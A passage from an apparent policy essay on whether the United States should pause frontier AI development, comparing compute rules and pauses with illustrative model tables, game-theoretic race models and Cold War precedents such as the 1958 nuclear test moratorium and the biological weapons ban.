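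ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute or automation to shrink the American lead considerably but not eliminate it. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months of lead. At that rate, American laboratories that gave up half of their research compute would eventually lose about three months of a six- or seven-month lead. Giving up three-quarters would eliminate the lead, unless China also learned less from American models because they were improving more slowly. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore seems right for moderate restrictions but doubtful for the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, which would cut capability research from perhaps half of a company's compute to a twentieth.

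Longer waits before release look better for the American lead. If copying and other fast following are worth six months to China, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. Similarly, in Gan's equation, a follower that learns only from public models falls back until those models are as far ahead of it as before. By then it is about six months further behind unreleased American models. ChinaTalk claims only that the true gap would probably hold and might widen. That caution is sensible, because spies and departing employees can pass on information about models before release.

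According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which limits what others can copy, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data. If that lasts, delaying a release would take less away from Chinese companies. But when a developer uses Claude to write software, Claude's actions remain visible, and a Chinese company can train on them and check the resulting code with tests. Software engineering is also where China has copied most and is closest to the American frontier. It is the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so delaying releases may still help there.

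However, a release delay does not postpone the arrival of dangerous capability, which still appears inside an American company on the same day. Only the public and the followers get it later. Under the AI Futures Project's rule about older models, by contrast, the public would probably get each model before the company could use it to build the next one, which would give society more time to respond.

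### Some domestic rules raise the total danger

A country can keep its lead and still make a catastrophe more likely. Gan estimates total risk by giving each country a monthly chance of causing a catastrophe. Part of that chance comes from using a powerful model, and part comes from training a stronger one. Safety research lowers both parts at every later level of capability. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does when the leader is going at full speed.

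The numbers are useful only for comparing policies, because they come from a scenario that the AI Futures Project made up as an example. In that scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 on the scale and carries a 75 percent risk. The follower races throughout the table. The first three columns assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger everywhere, for instance with a defensive intervention. The last column drops that assumption.

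| What the leader does | Total risk (%) | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total risk if the follower's danger continues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| Halts 12 months, moves research compute to safety | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
| Halts 12 months, gives all compute to customers | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 |
| Puts 5% into capability research, 25% into safety | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
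| Uses only older models for AI research | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |

The rule about older models lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75 percent to 68 percent, and the risk ceiling lowers it to 65 percent. But when the follower is racing, the two rules raise total risk from 80 percent to 87 and 97 percent, respectively. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the top of the scale, where models are most dangerous, and the follower uses that time to catch up, building equally powerful models with far less safety knowledge.

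Minimum compute shares behave differently because they hold capability research to the same small fraction from the beginning. This spreads the delay across the whole period of development, including the long early stretch when the follower is also weak. The extra safety research also helps. Gan's best share for capability research is 5 percent, and a much lower one backfires. At 0.85 percent, the leader itself causes almost no danger, but the follower races for so long that the total danger rises back to 67 percent.

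This goes against what the AI Futures Project wants. It prefers risk ceilings to fixed compute shares because a ceiling would slow companies late, when a month of delay is worth more and the models themselves can help with safety research. Its defenders have two good replies to Gan. First, the group's proposal would let the government relax the limit if China sped up, and its guess of a 40 percent risk under such a ceiling assumes that the United States stays ahead. Second, the damage from a ceiling nearly disappears if the winner cannot end the danger in the other country. On that assumption, racing and the risk ceiling both lead to a 99 percent risk, and the rule about older models is slightly better, at 97 percent. So Gan has a strong case against a rigid late slowdown, but only if finishing first would make everyone safe.

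Safety research accounts for most of the benefit of a short halt. A 12-month halt lowers the risk to 29 percent if the research compute moves to safety, but only to 71 percent if all the compute goes to customers. The second version is the AI Futures Project's simplest option, which it offers as a stopgap until something better is ready. Gan chose the value of a year of safety research, rather than measuring it, so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 percent to 40, the group's own guess for a risk ceiling.

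On the same assumptions, a 12-month halt that China joins leaves a 27 percent risk, barely lower than the 29 percent without China. In this model, China's participation matters mostly because it allows a longer pause. A joint 24-month halt would leave a 7 percent risk, but the United States could not halt alone for that long without falling behind.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project comes to a similar view without using the model. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. A short one-sided pause could still lower the risk substantially, but on his view domestic rules alone cannot make it as small as Amodei hopes.

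### Whether to save the lead for later

Many people who worry about AI still oppose an early pause because they think the United States should save its lead for the most dangerous stage. They argue that if two countries are level when AI begins to automate its own improvement, neither can stop to check whether its models are safe without falling behind, but a country that is a year ahead would have time to do so. A pause today would use up months of that lead on models that are not yet very dangerous.

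The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. Its members are confident that aggressive pacing should start around the point where companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether starting now would be good.

Whether the leader should save its lead for a later pause depends partly on whether the lead lasts. In Gan's model it lasts fairly well, since the leader's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months while both countries race. The best time for the leader to halt alone is at the start if the climb from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and month 14.8 if it takes 36 months. Neither result supports waiting until the end, and the model does not cover a pause before AI can automate machine learning engineering.

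In practice, a lead may not last. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China could get the same models shortly afterward. A country that slowed down while it improved its security might have a larger lead at the stage that matters. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that when a leader speeds up, its followers often speed up too. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A government that plans to wait might also never act. It could change its mind, or more dangerous models could already exist by the time it agrees that the threshold has been crossed.

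A leader can also rebuild its lead after a pause, so the argument is too simple when it treats the lead as something that can be used only once. In Gan's equation, a leader that resumes at full speed after a short halt moves much faster than the follower, so the gap grows again. The Institute for Progress's reasoning also implies a recovery, because it derives the lead from the compute ratio. A six-month pause that left that ratio unchanged would shorten the American lead by some months, but only temporarily. A pause just before the dangerous stage would leave no time to recover. An earlier pause would do lasting harm mainly if investors stopped funding American data centers, or if the pause lasted until China had passed the frontier.

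Lifland would use some of the United States' lead to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and would try to slow China down. This plan is reasonable only if the government sets a time limit on the talks beforehand. If China would need nine to twelve months to catch up, six months of talks would use up at least half of that time.

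A larger lead would make all these choices easier. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped China from evading export controls and distilling American models. That would be long enough for the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants. But the forecast depends on policies that governments have not fully adopted, and Anthropic would benefit from those policies.

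*An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues for slowing down as soon as possible and staying slow until superintelligence arrives, so that nobody has to choose the right moment to stop or restart. If only the leader slows down, this has the same problem as Gan's lowest research shares. The leader can stay ahead for years, but the follower spends those years training dangerous models.

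### Chips that pile up during a pause

A halt on training doesn't stop anyone from building data centers. When it ends, companies have more chips than before, and progress may jump. A commenter on the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* suggested that progress might partly catch up with its earlier trend after a pause.

Under Gan's assumptions about compute, the leader has four times as much compute after a 12-month halt and does research twice as fast at the same level of capability. The table shows how long it then needs to climb from 0 to 1.

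| Length of the leader's halt (months) | Months from restart to the top | Delay in reaching the top (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

In this model, a one-year pause would delay the most powerful AI by only about five months. The objection is correct that part of the delay is lost, but not all of it is. A longer pause always leads to a later finish, even though the model assumes that chips keep arriving at full speed during the pause.

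Gan's model cannot show whether a faster climb in capability is more dangerous, because it assumes that the training risk for each unit of capability gained does not depend on speed. A sudden jump therefore adds no extra risk, and the leader even benefits from spending fewer months at each dangerous level. But people who worry about accumulated chips fear that a jump would leave too little time to test the new AI models, fix problems or warn the government. Gan's model leaves out this danger, so the low risks it finds after a long halt do not address their concern.

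The jump after training restarts could also be smaller or larger than the compute alone suggests. It could be smaller because companies that cannot train new models may order fewer chips. It could be larger because, as the AI Futures Project notes, a company could generate training data during the halt for later use, and engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. The group compares unused compute to "dry tinder" and thinks it is mainly a problem for international agreements, because those could last for years. Its plan for such an agreement includes a threat of "mutually assured compute destruction". For a one-sided pause of several months, limiting research spending after the restart would probably be enough, if the government was willing to keep the leader slow while China was close behind.

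Accumulated chips have one effect that favors the country that paused. In Gan's model, if the leader halts alone for 36 months, the follower passes it after 12. The leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy and does its own research at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. If that were true, the leader might not lose the race even after a one-sided pause this long.

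That result doesn't hold for a stronger follower. The follower that needed 9.1 months to catch up, with roughly a fourteenth of the leader's compute, would reach the top in about month 37, shortly after the leader restarted and two or three months before the leader got there. After a 24-month halt, the leader would still finish first, but only by about four months, because the follower could learn from the leader again once the leader had overtaken it. The follower would lead for more than a year during that halt, however, and Gan cautions that even a temporary lead may be worth having if a country can use it before anyone reaches the top.

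### Sharing what the pause discovers

If the leader spends a pause on safety research and publishes the results, the follower's models might also become safer. This matters most if the leader cannot end the danger in other countries by finishing first. Gan makes that assumption and compares racing with a 12-month halt, both when the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own and when it does not.

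| | Follower uses only its own safety research | Follower also adopts half of the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Leader races | 99% | 94% |
| Leader halts for 12 months and does safety research | 94% | 47% |

A halt achieves little unless the leader also shares its safeguards, because the follower would still build increasingly capable models with weak safeguards. Sharing also achieves little without a halt, since both countries would build dangerous models before the leader had much to share. Doing both halves the risk, which is the best argument that a short pause without China could also reduce the danger from China.

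The leader's safety research helps only if the follower uses it. In the model, adopting the leader's safety methods takes none of the follower's compute and doesn't slow it down. That is true of some methods, and a Chinese company would have its own reasons to want a model that follows instructions. Other methods take a lot of compute or slow the company down considerably. The AI Futures Project's examples include less efficient designs whose reasoning humans can follow, and constant monitoring of AI agents by other AI systems. A company that is short of chips and close to taking the lead would have strong reason to leave those out.

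Publishing also helps the follower in ways the leader may not want. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, which a regulator could hardly separate. It would therefore make companies publish nearly everything they do with the compute they are required to spend on safety. A company would then gain little from passing off capability research as safety work, since its competitors would get the results too, but those competitors include Chinese companies. The group would therefore start by requiring about 5 percent of compute for safety, a share small enough to do no harm even if all of it advanced capability, and would let companies withhold code that reveals how their models are built. It advises against publishing all AI research unless other countries do the same.

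In a long pause, sharing research would become less useful just when China needed it most. Once Chinese models overtook American ones, American researchers would be testing their methods on weaker models than the ones that posed the danger. Some findings would still apply to the stronger models, but researchers could not check which ones without access to those models, which would be in China.

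## Why a state might refuse to join, or might stop alone

Gan assumed that the follower would keep racing whatever the leader did, but a real government could choose to pause. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, doesn't expect China to do so. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when a government would have reason to keep racing, as Bessent expects China to.

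### One game with three answers

Suppose two states must each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented for illustration. Being the sole leader is worth 100 to a state, parity is worth 50, and being behind is worth 10. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. Its chance is 5 percent if neither state races, *p*₁ if one does, and *p*₂ if both do.

A state's expected payoff is the value of its position times the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If both pause, each gets 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. If only one races, it gets 100 × (1 − *p*₁) and the other gets 10 × (1 − *p*₁). If both race, each gets 50 × (1 − *p*₂). The table shows one state's payoffs for three pairs of risks.

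| *p*₁ and *p*₂ | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 47.5 | 80 | 8 | 35 |
| 60% and 70% | 47.5 | 40 | 4 | 15 |
| 60% and 95% | 47.5 | 40 | 4 | 2.5 |

With risks of 20 and 30 percent, a state does better by racing whatever the other state does. It gets 80 instead of 47.5 if the other pauses, and 35 instead of 8 if the other races. So both race and get 35, although each would get 47.5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing in these terms.

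At 60 and 70 percent, racing alone is too dangerous to be worth it, so a state that trusts the other to pause will pause too. But if it expects the other to race, it will also race, because a payoff of 15 is better than 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It can end in a joint pause or a race, depending on what each state expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state should pause if it thinks the other is at least 59 percent likely to pause.

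At 60 and 95 percent, a state does best by pausing, even if it pauses alone. Its payoff from pausing alone is only 4, but joining the race would reduce that to 2.5.

### How much a second racer adds

If its rival pauses, a state should pause too if *p*₁ is above 52.5 percent. If its rival races, the state should pause only if a second racer would cut the chance of survival by more than four-fifths, because being behind is worth a fifth as much as parity.

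A high level of danger doesn't by itself justify stopping alone. If one state racing is as dangerous as two, a state gains no safety by dropping out and should keep racing even if the risk of catastrophe is 99 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. Its players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they have too much to lose by coming second.

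Gan's figures suggest that a government has less reason to stop alone if it expects victory to make it safe. If the winner can end the danger everywhere, the risk is 75 percent when the leader develops AI at full speed alone and 80 percent when both countries race. With those risks, this game becomes an assurance game, in which each country does best to pause only if the other does. If the winner cannot end the danger in the other country, the risk with two racers rises to 99 percent, and pausing becomes the best choice even if the other country races. The comparison is rough because Gan's two countries are not equals.

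The choice also depends on how much a state values second place. If being behind were worth 40 instead of 10, a state facing a 60 percent risk if it paused alone and a 70 percent risk if it raced would get 16 by pausing and 15 by racing. A state can therefore reasonably pause alone when its rival is less threatening, even if the level of danger is the same.

The two governments may also disagree about the risks. If Washington puts them at 60 and 70 percent but Beijing puts them at 20 and 30, Beijing will race, and Washington will race in response. More trust wouldn't help, because Washington would be right to expect Beijing to race, but better evidence of danger might. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, whom the Center for American Progress quotes, thinks one of the best ways to influence China is to show honestly what American researchers are observing and what they are doing about it.

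### What the formal models found

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

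Disaster is more likely when there is more enmity between teams and, in most cases, when there are more teams. Surprisingly, it can also be more likely when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with the highest enmity and *µ* = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front, whereas a team that knows nothing may already be well ahead, in which case cutting them would only add danger.

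That is awkward for anyone designing a joint pause, because inspectors would show each side how far the other had got. But the result relies on a strong assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, which means even the smallest cut in precautions can decide the race.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024) relaxed this assumption by adding luck. In its model of two states, the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves its chances. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 65 percent chance when it is 6.

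More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities can help, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, although states that discover a narrow one cut corners. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, openness was safer than secrecy until decisiveness reached about 6. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the American missile program of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when the United States had 40, it learned that the Soviets had four.

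Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as states become more certain about how to build a technology. If so, sharing information about AI is safest while nobody knows exactly how to build the most dangerous systems, and riskier when states are racing to finish building them.

The model's main weakness here is that neither state can leave the race. This especially affects the result that both states take fewer precautions when the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, since each then benefits less from its own care. In the game above, where states can stop, a more dangerous second racer can be a reason to pause.

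Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centers before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, a few people would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

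Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would rather hold back together than race. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They therefore argue that inspection could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

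The logic is sound, but the numbers are arbitrary. So are the ones used here: with them, the required confidence was 59 percent instead of 11. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so a government could accept everything they say about military advantage and still trust its own engineers to keep control. The threat to liberal democracy also gives China's leaders no obvious reason to stop. The risk of war is harder for either side to dismiss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on Katzke and Futerman's work, predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

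Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint with two co-authors from the Future of Life Institute, tried to calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before states would stop. In their model, a state can pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which makes it more likely to win but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest where small advantages count heavily, the model's formulas imply that a state should match a rival's pause if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. To pause alone, it would have to think a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad.

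They also found that the leader should pause alone, however bad a catastrophe would be, if it would win 95 percent of the time when both states make the same choice. In that case, the follower should keep racing unless the catastrophe is 3.9 times as bad as victory is good. In the model, a paused leader stays in the contest and still wins about 81 percent of the time, so the result fits a short one-sided American pause with a large lead much better than an open-ended one.

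Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) are more optimistic about the follower in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. This is another reason to end a one-sided pause before China catches up.

### When "we stop if you stop" is credible

A government that doesn't want to stop alone can offer to stop if its rival does, as President Kennedy did for atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963. The offer combines a promise to stop if the rival stops with a threat to continue if it doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat is believable but the promise is not, because the state would gain by racing once its rival had stopped. In the assurance game, both are believable. If a state would do best to pause even while its rival races, its promise is believable but its threat is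 not, and a rival that knows this can keep racing.

Company leaders have said they are in something like an assurance game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favor a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Anthropic's June 2026 call for a way to slow or pause development was also conditional. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

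*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with the exchange between Hassabis and Amodei and models two firms that each decide when, if ever, to stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point, because the first knows that the second will follow. If the news arrives late, each prefers to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Both may race until disaster strikes if detection is slow enough, or if each thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can even make an early stop less likely, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof.

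The assumption that nobody can restart is the weak point, because a conditional offer to pause depends on being able to resume. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If getting ahead of safety research is dangerous enough, firms keep pace with it. At moderate levels of danger, either keeping pace or racing can last. Keeping pace is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its newest capabilities until release, as American companies often do for months. Both papers model profit-maximizing firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

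A state's offer to pause is more credible when its rival can quickly see whether it has stopped, when it can restart if the rival doesn't follow, and when its government can make its companies comply. Public promises alone are weak. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic pledge could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, so they rely on inspection. Bessent's remark was not an offer. The Center for American Progress points out that it leaves open whether Washington would reconsider if China cooperated.

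China has another reason to refuse that the simple game leaves out. A joint pause would leave it behind the United States rather than level with it. Suppose the pause is worth 70 to the United States and 30 to China. At risks of 60 and 70 percent, China would expect 28.5 from joining and 40 from racing alone, so it would race. It would join only if it thought racing alone carried a risk above 71.5 percent, or if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a trade in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, depending on the size of the gap between the two. It would also require the United States to share technology with a country it is trying to keep behind.

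The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that serious talks require both governments to understand how bad losing control of AI would be, but not to trust each other. China's Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The center adds that Beijing probably worries more about an accident at an American lab than at one of its own, so Beijing should want to know how Washington plans to prevent one.

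Muhammad Amir of Deakin University takes the opposing view in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He argues that a freeze requires each side to give up an advantage on trust, and that it fails as soon as one suspects the other of cheating. He would rather start with measures that benefit a state even if its rival doesn't adopt them, such as requiring a human decision before any use of lethal force.

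Amir is right that a shared interest in avoiding disaster does not guarantee a pause, because in an assurance game both sides have that interest and may still race. But he exaggerates how fragile a pause would be. In the example with risks of 60 and 70 percent, a state should keep pausing until it thinks the chance that the other is racing is above 41 percent. The Center for American Progress has shown why the two governments should talk, but not that either would comply, which is harder to show.

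### Motives that the game leaves out

Governments don't train most frontier models, and companies have their own reasons to continue. In Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so the firm may race when society would want it to slow down. Fudan University notes that Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June 2026, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic called for the pause mechanism three days later and released two new models on 9 June. The Fudan analysis takes this as evidence that the call was partly marketing, but a company that wants everyone to stop and won't stop alone would also be expected to act this way. Established companies could even favor a pause to protect their revenue, since limits on training would make it harder for new competitors to catch up.

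Military use gives governments a more immediate reason to refuse. Armed forces already use frontier models, and a pause would deny them better ones even if China stopped too, whereas in the game a state loses by pausing only if its rival pulls ahead. On 1 May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to run advanced AI on its classified networks. Such secret work also gives a rival more reason to doubt that a pause is real.

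The game also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list this as one limit of their model, because an American president faces elections every four years and may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. Voters may give a president little credit for a disaster that a pause prevented, but they would immediately see drawbacks such as lower investment or a Chinese model at the top of the rankings.

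Many experts also doubt that the danger is real or close. The Fudan analysis quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, who says Anthropic's evidence shows faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from AI that improves itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects physical limits to slow any such self-improvement. A government that believes them will see either a prisoner's dilemma or no serious danger.

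Governments may also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. If Beijing thinks the risk is 60 percent when the United States races but only 20 percent when China does, it will want the United States to pause and still expect to gain by racing alone. So if the Center for American Progress is right about Beijing's fears, those fears might lead Beijing to welcome an American pause without joining it.

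### Third states that gain by staying out

If the United States and China both paused, every other country would be safer, whether or not it had joined. A third state could enjoy that safety while it kept training frontier models, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose that each of ten smaller states has a position worth 10 and could raise it to 20 by training through the pause, while adding one percentage point to a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. If the other nine join, a state can expect 9.5 by joining and 18.8 by staying out. If all ten stay out, the risk rises to 15 percent, but each can still expect 17. The smaller states could therefore gain even if all of them refused, while the United States and China, which paused, would fall from 47.5 to 42.5.

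Adding more racers also makes the problem worse in the formal models. When teams know no one's capability, including their own, the formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives no risk with two teams but a 60 percent risk with five. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more players, a moratorium would make sense for each state in fewer situations.

Fudan University argues that a pause could never cover everyone, since thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups work on AI. That overstates the problem for a pause on only the largest training runs, because very few of these groups have enough chips for such runs, and most advanced chips are in the United States and China. A short joint pause could therefore probably work despite some free-riding. During a long one, other countries would have time to buy chips and build on the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already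 released.

A third state might gain even more by hosting other countries' training runs. American and Chinese companies that could not train models at home would have reason to rent data centers in a country outside the agreement, as Chinese companies have already done in Malaysia to get around export controls. Such a country could undermine a pause without any developers of its own, because its customers would already know how to build a frontier model.

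## Earlier cases in which one power held back first

Governments have sometimes given up a weapon or a product before their rivals agreed to do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed three years later. In 1969 the United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against them while secretly building more. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country eventually gave up those chemicals. The outcomes depended on which countries did not take part, whether anyone could detect a violation, how much the first country lost by holding back, and whether others had reason to follow.

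### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1964

The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt to its nuclear tests, at the end of March 1958. The announcement put Washington under heavy political pressure at a time when people around the world feared radioactive fallout. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain stopped theirs too. All three countries, including the Soviet Union, ran some last tests that autumn and then stopped, without a treaty or inspectors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts these events from declassified American documents.

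Eisenhower's scientific advisers thought the United States could safely stop testing nuclear weapons because it was ahead. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the country to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958. The Pentagon wanted to resume testing almost from the start of the pause.

France stayed out of the moratorium on nuclear tests and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Neither superpower resumed its own tests in response, and the moratorium lasted another year and a half. France was too far behind to affect the balance between them.

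Anyone with the right instruments could detect a nuclear test in the air, but underground tests were harder to detect. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could pick up atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and nine out of ten underground tests of five kilotons or more. American officials then became more pessimistic, partly because the Air Force had overestimated how many small Soviet earthquakes could be confused with bombs. Its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. A physicist at RAND, a military research institute, also calculated that a bomb set off in an enormous underground cavity might give a signal 200 times weaker. In April 1961 the head of the CIA could not tell President Kennedy whether the Soviets were cheating, and said that detecting a small test would be a "matter of luck".

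The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion the next day. More than 40 tests followed in two months. The sensors could not detect the preparations, which Kennedy said had gone on in secret for many months while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating (address published as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, White House, 1962).

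Matching the Soviet tests took much longer than detecting them. The first American test, on 15 September, was underground and yielded only 2.6 kilotons. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets. Kennedy chose some of that delay because he worried about world opinion and wanted to give diplomacy another chance. But he also argued that a free country could not keep its best scientists and large laboratories waiting for a rival to break an agreement. He promised never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

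The moratorium reduced the United States' lead but did not end it. Kennedy admitted that the Soviets had made substantial gains, especially in large but light warheads. The Soviets had by then held 30 tests of one megaton or more, while the United States had held 20 before the moratorium. American and British experts agreed in December 1961 that the United States still had the overall advantage, but they thought the Soviets could gain it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere.

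Kennedy tried restraint again in June 1963, when he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In a passage reprinted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he called this "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help achieve one. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

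Kennedy's pledge probably improved the mood for negotiating the treaty, but both sides already had reasons to want one. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to isolate China. The three governments had agreed on high-level talks before Kennedy spoke. The United States also gave up little by making the pledge, because the two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 and it could continue testing underground.

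The treaty covered only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. A complete ban had failed over inspections. Washington asked for eight to ten inspections a year and would have settled for five, while Moscow would allow no more than three and later none. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The arms race continued through underground testing, which became routine. Some of these tests leaked radioactive gas across borders. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the leaks may have breached the treaty, but neither superpower was publicly criticized for them.

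More than a hundred other countries signed the treaty, but France and China refused. Kennedy's advisers had hoped that it would put pressure on China's nuclear program or at least isolate Beijing. Kennedy had his negotiator sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the program, but Khrushchev ignored the hints. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980. France held 50 in the South Pacific.

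The three original parties kept to the treaty anyway. China was years behind them, and they could still improve their own weapons through underground tests. The United States had also insisted on a withdrawal clause, with Chinese tests in mind. For three decades, until 1993, it kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing, at a total cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion, although Kennedy had called a version of this standby impossible in 1962.

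### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons for attack. The United States destroyed its stocks and converted the factories over the next few years. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* shows that Nixon kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation in the same decision, and the country still had its nuclear arsenal.

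Nixon (1969) also supported the aims of a British draft treaty and said he would try to ensure it had "necessary safeguards". The final treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, had fewer safeguards than the draft. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both the ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

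Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their germ weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and, on paper, followed the American example. The program eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them run by a supposedly civilian organization. Its reserve factories could have begun making germ weapons by the thousands of tons within a year of being ordered to.

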